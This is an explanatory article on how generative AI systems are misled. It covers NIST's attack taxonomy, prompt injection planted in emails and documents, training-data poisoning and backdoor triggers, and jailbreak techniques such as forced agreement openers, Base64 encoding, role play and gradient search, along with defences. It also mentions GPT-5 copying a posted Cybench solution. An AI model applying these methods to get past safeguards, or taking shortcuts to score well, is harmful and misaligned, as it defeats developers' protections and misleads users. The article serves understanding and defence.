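# How adversaries mislead generative AI, and why no defence is complete

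## What it means to mislead an AI system

Misdirecting an AI system means getting it to act against the intent of its developer, operator or user by controlling something it takes in, such as a typed request, a web page or part of its training data. On 4 January 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that no foolproof method yet existed for protecting AI from misdirection, and advised developers and users to be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise.

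The announcement introduced *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), a report by four researchers from NIST, Northeastern University and the company Robust Intelligence. The report covers both predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Part of NIST's reasoning was that the datasets behind these systems are far too large for people to monitor and filter. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist and the report's first author, added that theoretical problems in securing AI algorithms remained unsolved, and that people who denied this were "selling snake oil".

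Official advice has since remained just as cautious. In December 2025, David C warned security professionals to beware of products that claim to "stop" attacks that use planted instructions, in a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt.

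### Altered road signs

Researchers first studied misdirection in systems that sort inputs into categories. The updated *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 other researchers showed that altered messages could get past the simple classifiers used in spam filters. Around 2013 two groups independently found a general way to mislead neural networks with altered inputs. An attacker who can inspect the network starts from a picture x, chooses a wrong label t, and searches for the smallest change δ that makes the network assign t to x + δ. The search uses the network's gradients, which show how the score for t would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The resulting change is often too small for a person to notice.

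Later work applied the method to physical objects. One group fooled a classifier built to recognise road signs by putting black and white stickers on real signs. In its 2024 announcement, NIST gave two similar examples: markings that make a driverless car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and confusing lane markings that make it veer off the road. In these cases the attacker doesn't break into any system. The error comes from the altered input, while the camera and software work as built.

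An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label while keeping the picture within a small measured distance of the original. Text has no comparably exact test, because two sentences can differ by one word and mean opposite things, and a request to a chatbot has many acceptable answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, argues that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and the lack of an exact test is part of the reason.

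### How a language system assembles its input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, called its context, it computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Chat models work the same way, as Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers. The model receives the conversation a user sees on screen as a single sequence to continue.

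Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up abilities its developers want along with some they do not. Further training makes it useful and more restrained. In one common method, people write example answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Safety training is the part of this work meant to curb harmful or unwanted output, for instance by making a refusal the likely response to a dangerous request. It leaves many of the underlying abilities in place, and attackers can try to draw them out.

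The text in a model's context comes from several sources. A developer who builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's request and say what the product is for and how it should behave. The surrounding software separates these pieces of text with special tokens that label the role of each. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the format used by its open-weight gpt-oss models lists five roles, in order of priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (results from other software). Training is meant to teach the model to follow this ranking, whereas the permissions on a computer block a forbidden operation whatever anyone writes in a file. David C says that current models in general enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

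Two common designs give the model text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate search system finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents and adds them to the context. This lets the model answer from a company's current files, for example, without retraining, but anyone who can edit the documents can also insert text for the model to read.

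An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly and lets the model's outputs trigger actions such as sending email or running code. After each action the software adds the result to the context, and the model's next output depends on it. An agent may repeat this loop many times between user instructions. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, have pointed out that agents increasingly work on outside material, including emails, websites and code repositories.

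### One email, step by step

For example, a user might ask the assistant in a mail program to summarise the newest message, in which a colleague has moved a meeting from Thursday to Friday. By the time the summary appears, the assistant's context holds five pieces of text.

| Step | Text in the context | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt: help with mail, keep summaries short, and a description of a tool that fetches messages | The developer |
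| 2 | A request to summarise the newest message | The user |
| 3 | A tool call asking for that message | The model, working from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The email itself | The colleague who sent it |
| 5 | The summary: the meeting is now on Friday | The model, working from everything above |

At step 3, the model produces a short piece of structured text that names the tool and the message to fetch, and the software stops generating when it reaches a special token. Ordinary program code, not the model, then fetches the email from the mailbox, labels it as a tool result and appends it. The software runs the model again on the whole sequence, including the system prompt. OpenAI's guide describes the same cycle for a weather lookup, in which the tool result is a temperature and a note that it is sunny.

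The risk arises at step 4. A weather service returns a number in a fixed form, but an email can contain anything. Anyone who knows the user's address can send one, even without an account with the assistant's maker. A conventional mail program only displays the sender's words for a person to read. Here they enter the same sequence as the developer's instructions, perhaps before the user has seen them, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. The colleague's message is harmless and the summary is correct, but a hostile sender could write a sentence that looks like an instruction to the assistant, and the model might follow it.

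The harm a hostile email can do depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can only display text, the sender can at worst spoil the summary, but if it can also forward or delete mail, a sender who influences the model's output could get mail forwarded or deleted.

The table leaves out one group that shaped the result, the people who wrote the model's training text. Anyone who slipped material into that text had a chance to affect the summary long before the email arrived.

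### Attacks, mistakes and unintended aims

If the summary had given the wrong day without anyone arranging it, that would be an ordinary error, which is a different subject. Vassilev and colleagues leave inaccuracy and similar flaws out of their 2025 report because these flaws cause failures without any adversary. Such failures are fairly common. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the document that sets out how its models should behave, that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons its developers did not intend, and then behave differently in a new situation.

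A more troubling possibility is that training gives a model an aim nobody intended, which it pursues even when every text in its context is harmless. Here too the cause is inside the model, so screening emails would not help. Some real behaviour is hard to classify. When CAISI reviewed models' results on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had got its answer from a solution posted online. Nobody had planted the solution to mislead the model, so this was not misdirection. It is harder to tell whether the model was pursuing an aim of its own or merely taking a shortcut that scored well, and one example cannot settle that.

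The definition of misdirection also depends on whose intent the system serves. A hostile email sender works against both the user and the developer. A user who coaxes a chatbot into producing forbidden material gets what they asked for but defeats the developer's intent. An assistant that accurately summarises an email full of lies has not been misled, though its user may be.

Distinguishing attacks from mistakes matters in practice because attackers respond to repairs. An engineer who fixes the bug that turned Friday into Thursday can expect it to stay fixed, but an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another and may well find one in the gaps that training left. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accordingly treats poor generalisation outside the training data and failure under attack as separate problems, even though a single model may have both.

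### Averages and worst cases

Machine learning researchers usually judge a system by its average performance. They test it on examples resembling those it will meet in use, and report the share it gets right as its accuracy. This measure is sensible when inputs are chosen without regard to the system's weaknesses, as is the case with most emails. For example, a colleague who emails to move a meeting is not trying to find wording that will confuse an AI summariser.

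An attacker looks for inputs that make a system fail, so security specialists ask how the system performs on the worst input an opponent can find. A summariser might garble one ordinary email in ten thousand, always because the message contains an odd arrangement of text that honest correspondents almost never use. Its accuracy on ordinary mail is 99.99 per cent. But a sender who discovers the arrangement can put it in every message, and the summariser's accuracy on that sender's mail is then zero.

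*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a formal version of the security question. For a model f and a set 𝔄 of attacks that count as admissible,

$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

Risk(a, f) is the risk to the model under attack a, and the supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no attack's risk exceeds. In practice, this is the risk from the most damaging attack in the set. Adding weaker attacks to the set doesn't change the score, but adding one that always works reduces it to zero.

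The definition also shows why robustness is hard to measure. Nobody can try every possible piece of text, so testers report the worst result among the attacks they tried, and the true worst case is at least that bad. A low attack success rate can mean that the system is strong or that the testers didn't think of stronger attacks. The second explanation deserves weight because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) regularly misses failures before deployment.

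An attack on an AI agent is more likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. In early tests, CAISI staff attacked agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, reports that the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent when the testers repeated the attacks several times. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of success on each independent try, about 82 per cent would have succeeded within two tries and more than 98 per cent within five. The smaller rise suggests that the average combined attacks that nearly always worked with others that seldom did. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, reports a similar pattern in more recent models, whose overall scores concealed weaknesses in particular scenarios that an attacker could choose to target repeatedly.

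Improving a system's average performance does not reliably improve its worst-case performance. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and that systems optimised to withstand attack may lose some accuracy. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* already treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance, because a machine could come close to human results on ordinary images and still fail in ways a person would not.

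Worst-case thinking can go too far, because hardly any system would look acceptable against an opponent with unlimited time and full access, and real attackers have limited resources. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) places practical problems on a spectrum between the average and the worst case. The assessment of a system therefore depends heavily on which attacks are in the set 𝔄. The maker of a spam filter might reasonably consider only senders who cannot see how the filter works, whereas someone testing a self-driving car's vision system may want to know the worst that could happen. For the email assistant, a realistic set has to include at least any text that a stranger could send.

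## The attack categories in NIST's taxonomy

A tester deciding which attacks to count against the email assistant can use the list in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The latest final edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. For generative AI, they sort attacks mainly by goal and means of control.

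### What attackers want

The taxonomy lists four attacker goals. Three are adapted from computer security, where the traditional aims are to protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The fourth, misuse enablement, is new with generative AI.

An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and consistent use of the system. Text planted in a web page might tell the model to do a long task before answering, or that it isn't allowed to use its search tool. It might also make the model replace ordinary letters with lookalike characters, which a reader would hardly notice but which could break the next program that processes the output.

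An integrity violation makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker. The output may look normal. A chatbot with web access might summarise a source wrongly, leave out certain sources or recommend a fraudulent product, and a user who relies on it for research may not check.

In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains information that the system holds but should not release, such as its training data or the private documents it searches. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, so a prompt that begins a memorised passage can lead the model to complete it. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, though the models sometimes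 attached it to the wrong person.

Misuse enablement means getting round restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. The main example is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce material its developer meant it to refuse. The taxonomy does not divide jailbreaks by subject, because the same techniques tend to work for any kind of forbidden material.

Misdirection can serve any of these goals, but the taxonomy also includes attacks that don't mislead the model. In one such attack, Carlini and colleagues sent specially designed queries to commercial language models and used the answers to work out the width of the models' internal layers and most of the contents of one layer. The researchers learned something the owners had kept secret, but the models had answered as they were built to and had not acted against anyone's intent.

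### What attackers can control

The email assistant shows how three of the taxonomy's four capabilities differ. Anyone who slips text into the model's training data has training data control. The user, who types requests, has query access. The colleague who sends an email has resource control, which is control over material the system reads while it is running.

Model control is the ability to change a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. An attacker may not have to break into anything to get it. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and some sell a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples.

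These capabilities vary in degree, as does the attacker's knowledge of the model. Query access is more useful to an attacker if the service also reveals how probable the model found each token, or lets customers adjust how the software picks the next token. White-box attackers know everything about the model, including its parameters, black-box attackers know almost nothing, and grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker may know the email assistant's design in detail but only be able to send it emails.

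The table gives an example for each combination of goal and capability.

| Goal | Training data control | Query access | Resource control | Model control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Poisoned documents teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase | A user sends requests that take excessive computing time | A web page sets the model a long task before it answers | No entry in the 2025 index |
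| Integrity violation | Poisoned code samples lead a coding assistant to suggest insecure code | A user gets an agent to run hostile database commands | An email makes the assistant summarise other messages wrongly | A supplier offers a model with a hidden backdoor |
| Privacy compromise | A backdoor makes a model reveal private data after a trigger phrase | A user extracts the system prompt | An email makes the assistant forward private mail to the attacker | A customer fine-tunes a model until it reveals personal data from pre-training |
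| Misuse enablement | A phrase planted in training works as a jailbreak for any request | A user jailbreaks a chatbot | A shared document carries a jailbreak into the context | A user fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing |

Vassilev and colleagues describe most of these attacks, but they list backdoors under privacy without giving an example. They treat a jailbreak hidden in a document mainly as a way to violate integrity. This makes sense because the user is then usually the victim and isn't seeking forbidden output.

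The columns are probably more useful than the rows to someone defending a system. A company whose assistant reads only documents edited by its own staff is much less exposed to resource control than one whose assistant reads incoming mail. If both companies bought the same model, they face the same risks from its training data.

Each attack in the taxonomy's index has an identifier that engineers can cite. Data poisoning, for example, is NISTAML.013. Indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the system will read, is NISTAML.015. It appears under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use it against all three. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on one page of the index. The main text also uses two identifiers, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, that the index omits.

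### From evasion to agents

The 2023 edition, which NIST released in January 2024, used different categories. According to SecurityWeek, NIST cautioned at the time that there is no silver bullet. NIST's announcement named four types of attack. Evasion attacks alter an input after the system is in use, as with the stickers on road signs. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. Privacy attacks extract sensitive information. Abuse attacks feed the system false information through a source it legitimately consults, such as a web page an attacker has tampered with.

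That list mixed methods with purposes. A poisoned model that leaked private data would have belonged under both poisoning, which is a method, and privacy, which is something an attacker violates. The 2025 edition separates the two. Abuse, as the announcement called it, now appears mostly as indirect prompt injection, an attack that depends on resource control and can serve several goals. Misuse enablement covers getting round a system's restrictions. Evasion now appears only in the index for predictive AI, although a planted sentence, like a sticker on a road sign, works by altering the input to a trained system.

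Vassilev and colleagues gave agents only a short section in the 2025 taxonomy. They warned that a hijacked agent could run an attacker's code or send data out of the system it works in, and noted that research on agent security was still at an early stage. The index had no heading for agents. Taking over an agent through a planted email came under indirect prompt injection, the same entry as merely spoiling a summary.

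NIST has since given agents much more attention. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked the public for information on how to secure them. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, according to a bulletin NIST (2026) sent out the same day. It keeps a general index of attacks and adds a second one for attacks on agents. The second index should help engineers refer precisely to an attack whose damage comes from the agent's tools.

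The draft also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI", because President Trump directed federal agencies to replace the older term in an executive order of 29 September 2026. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in NIST's draft the term covers the same field as "AI" did, including ordinary chatbots, and does not imply that the systems have surpassed people.

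### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Because this changes the model's parameters, everyone who uses the model is exposed until its developer retrains or replaces it, even if the documents they give it contain nothing suspicious. A hostile email, by contrast, affects only the contexts it enters.

Attackers have this opportunity because developers need so much text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. No single organisation controls all of it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses with labels. The publisher checks the pages when compiling the list, but developers download them later, perhaps after several years. If a site's owner has let its registration lapse in the meantime, an attacker can buy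 the domain and put different content at the same address. Anyone who then uses the unchanged list downloads the attacker's text.

Later stages of training are also vulnerable. The example answers and preference ratings used in them often come from many people, some of whom could submit hostile ones. There is far less of this data than pre-training text, so a few bad examples might have more effect.

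Some poisoning simply makes a model worse. Targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on particular subjects, for instance by making it summarise incorrectly any text that mentions a certain name. A backdoor ties the unwanted behaviour to a trigger, usually a word or phrase that the attacker chooses. If f is the model that clean data would have produced, f′ the poisoned model, t the trigger and B the set of outputs the attacker wants, then a successful backdoor gives roughly

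$$f'(x) \approx f(x) \quad \text{for ordinary inputs } x, \qquad f'(x \oplus t) \in B$$

where x ⊕ t is the input with the trigger added. Training produces this result in the usual way. The poisoned examples contain the trigger followed by the unwanted output, and the model learns to predict the one from the other, just as it learns that a question tends to precede an answer.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because, by definition, the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. It could perform extremely well on average and still fail whenever the attacker uses the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. If it consisted of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities.

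The trigger's effect depends on the attacker's aim. Researchers have shown that poisoned preference ratings can turn a phrase into a universal jailbreak, which anyone can type to get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Other researchers have led code-suggestion models to propose insecure code, which a programmer might accept without noticing the flaw.

People also use "poisoning" more loosely, to describe an attacker adding a hostile document to the knowledge base that a retrieval system searches. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and deleting the document removes the problem. The taxonomy treats such an attack as resource control.

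### How many documents it takes

Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that an attacker might need to poison only a relatively small portion of a dataset. If that portion were the same for every model, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply proportionally more poisoned text.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experimental evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to use computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each pairing a trigger phrase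 with random tokens. They wanted to create a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after it met the trigger but write normally until then.

To test whether the amount of clean text mattered, they also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the standard amount. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by how much less predictable a model's writing became when the trigger was present.

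In models of every size tested, 100 documents did not reliably produce the backdoor, but 250 were enough. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the training text, and that share shrank as the training set grew.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
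| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the poisoning less effective. A plausible reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing, so training on clean documents does not change the model's response to it. The researchers also found that when they poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total.

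The result is strong evidence about the backdoor and model sizes the researchers tested. That backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and does limited damage. The researchers left open whether a near-constant number of poisoned samples would also suffice for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, and whether the pattern continues in larger models. The leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through further training that might weaken a backdoor.

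An attacker outside the laboratory also has to get the documents into the training set. Writing 250 web pages takes little effort, but the attacker cannot be sure that a developer will collect them or that the developer's filters will let them through. Even so, the experiment shows that developers cannot rely on the size of a modern dataset to protect the model trained on it.

### Poisoned models and other supplies

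Many companies that offer AI products adapt a model trained by another organisation, so an attacker can supply one that already contains a backdoor. NIST calls this model poisoning and classes it as a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victim through something the victim obtained from someone else. Adapting the model may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned a model for their own purposes, and others in which they persisted after additional safety training.

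A company can check open-source software by having someone read the code, but there is no comparable way to read the billions of numbers that make up a model's parameters and see what they will do. Researchers have tried to find backdoors by studying a model's internal computations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, and to detect triggers when they appear in use. It is uncertain how well such methods can work. Goldwasser and colleagues have described a class of backdoors that would be undetectable in theory. If attackers could make them work in practice, a buyer would depend heavily on the honesty of everyone who helped train the model.

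There are better defences against the purchase of lapsed domains. The publisher of a dataset can compute a cryptographic hash of every page, a short string that changes if anyone alters the page, and release the hashes with the addresses. A developer who downloads a page computes its hash again and discards the page if the two differ. This catches pages that changed after the publisher recorded them, but not pages that were already hostile. It also discards pages with harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake.

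Developers can also filter the data for suspicious documents, but a few hundred among billions are hard to find, especially if they look like ordinary writing. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the system around it so that hostile output does less harm.

### A second list, organised by harm

NIST also catalogues what can go wrong with generative AI in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, or AI 600-1, published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. The Profile starts from twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, whether or not anyone attacks the system, whereas the taxonomy starts from what an attacker wants and can control.

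| Risk in the Profile | What it concerns | How misdirection could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A jailbreak |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents with confidence | Seldom; these are mostly ordinary errors |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement and advice on harming oneself or others | A jailbreak |
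| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | Extraction by a user or through planted instructions |
| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume | Only through attacks that waste computing time |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Unfair results for some groups, and outputs that are too uniform | Poisoned training data |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, or emotional attachment to it | Trusting users are less likely to notice a misled system |
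| Information integrity | Disinformation and other unreliable content | Planted text that a chatbot repeats |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Prompt injection and data poisoning |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | Extraction of memorised text |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual abuse imagery and similar material | A jailbreak |
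| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models and software that nobody has properly checked | A poisoned dataset or model |

The Profile discusses prompt injection and data poisoning under information security. The other risks in the right-hand column are possible results of a successful attack, so one jailbreak might involve two or three of the twelve.

The lists differ in how they treat an error such as the email assistant saying a meeting is on Thursday when the colleague has moved it to Friday. If the model made the mistake on its own, the Profile counts it as confabulation and the taxonomy doesn't cover it. If a hostile message caused the mistake, the taxonomy classes it as an integrity violation through indirect prompt injection, and the Profile puts the attack under information security. A company that used only the Profile would have a broad view of possible harms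 but a less detailed account of how an attacker might cause them.

Following either document is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that their report creates no legal standard or requirement, and they don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what it uses the system for. The November 2026 draft belongs to the same series of reference works, and NIST may still revise it in response to comments.

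## Users who talk a model out of its restrictions

A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the person using the system. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and usually loses a few seconds when an attempt fails.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an explanation of jailbreaks that researchers still use. When a model refuses a prompt, the attacker submits an altered version, and the attack succeeds if the reply is on topic for the original prompt. Even inaccurate replies counted as successes, because the study was about why refusals fail. Later tests on dangerous subjects used a stricter standard for success.

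### Two gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. One, which they called competing objectives, arises because developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and these objectives can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would be a poor answer by the standards of the first two objectives.

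Some attacks tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. It then predicts the next token from a context that includes its own opening words. In ordinary text, people who have just agreed to something rarely refuse in the next sentence, so a refusal becomes unlikely and the model gives the forbidden answer. When researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which suggests that the agreement mattered, not just the instruction to begin a certain way. Other attacks forbid the words that refusals usually contain. When researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies, the prompts produced no forbidden answers.

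The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can handle many kinds of input for which it was never trained to refuse requests. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could follow requests written in Base64, presumably because their pre-training data included it. Their safety training probably included nothing similar, and they answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English. Ciphers, translation into other languages and unusual output formats can have the same effect.

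To test the theory, the researchers collected 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. They added 317 written by GPT-4, keeping only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused. Attacks built on the two weaknesses succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 in the smaller set. That set was a hard test because the developers had used similar examples to guide their safety training.

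The models of 2023 are long obsolete, and their makers have trained against many of the tricks that worked on them, but the argument about why those tricks worked has lasted better. Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because adding parameters leaves the conflict between objectives in place and a more capable model can handle more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with the success rate of attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

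More recently, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model could resist individually. The hypothesis was that a combination can fall outside the range of safety training even when each technique falls inside it. If so, training against a list of known jailbreaks will leave gaps, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list.

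### How attackers find jailbreaks

People found the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media. Many used elaborate role play, asking the model to speak as a character with no restrictions. These jailbreaks are readable, and the same wording often works for many requests, so a new user can copy one without understanding it.

Numerical optimisation is closer to the attacks on image classifiers. The attacker, who needs the model's parameters, picks a reply the model should refuse to give and searches for extra text that makes that reply more probable. Text can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can, so the search has to swap whole tokens. The program uses gradients to find promising swaps, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text is often gibberish to a human reader.

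Attackers can also use another language model to write a prompt, read the reply and revise the next attempt. Developers now attack their own products this way on a large scale. OpenAI has an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, to search for general jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates general jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

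A jailbreak found on one model often works on others. A September 2026 episode of CyberScoop's security podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, discussed jailbreaks that came from small models with public parameters and transferred directly to leading commercial ones. Researchers have not fully settled why this happens, but a likely reason is that developers train on overlapping text with similar methods, so their models have similar gaps. For instance, if an attack works because a model's objectives compete, any model trained on the same objectives could be open to it. An optimised string that exploits a quirk of one model's parameters is probably less likely to work on other models.

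Keeping a model's parameters secret protects it only partly, because attacks can transfer between models. An attacker can run the numerical search on a public model, where gradients are available, and then try the results on a commercial one.

### Training the model to resist

The most direct defence is refusal training. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, including known jailbreaks, or to give a safe answer. They mix in harmless requests that look similar, because the model might otherwise learn to refuse anything that mentions a poison or a password. In adversarial training, they also add the latest successful prompts from an automated attacker, and repeat the process as the attacker improves.

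OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that these attacks can have large effects. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and tested it without its filters on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of attacks refused by each model, including two smaller models released later that month.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
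| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison favours the newer models. OpenAI generated the prompts by having attacker models work against earlier versions of GPT, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data, so training on the same attacks doesn't fully explain Astra's scores.

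Even if a model resists 97.3 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore ran a separate test in which attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model fails if any one of a given number of attempts succeeds. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. But it was slightly less useful on harmless biology questions, where its score for avoiding needless refusals was 0.978, down from GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.989.

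Refusal training changes what a model writes, while circuit breakers, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change what happens inside it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a representation. If a harmful answer produces much the same representation however the attacker got the model to start writing it, training on the representation might stop attacks that nobody had foreseen.

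The method uses a set of harmful texts h and a set of ordinary texts o. Let r be the representation in the original model and r′ the one in the model under training. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = c_1 \max\big(0, \cos(r(h), r'(h))\big) + c_2 \,\lVert r(o) - r'(o) \rVert^2$$

where c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the terms. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the first term pushes the representation of harmful text away from its old direction until the two are unrelated. The second keeps ordinary text where it was, to preserve the model's abilities. A model treated this way may begin a forbidden answer and then break down into nonsense. The defence depends on an unfamiliar attack producing a familiar representation, and attackers who tailored their methods to circuit breakers later got past them.

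### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Because screening is its only task, in principle it has no competing goal of being helpful for an attacker to exploit. It can still suffer from mismatched generalisation, failing on kinds of text that its training did not cover. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker filter cannot interpret.

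The best documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution is a set of written rules about which content is acceptable. A language model uses the rules to generate many example conversations, and the filter learns from these to tell acceptable content from unacceptable content. If a new danger appears, the developer can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter without changing the model it protects. The original design had one filter for the user's prompt and another that scored the reply as the model produced it, so it could cut off an answer partway through.

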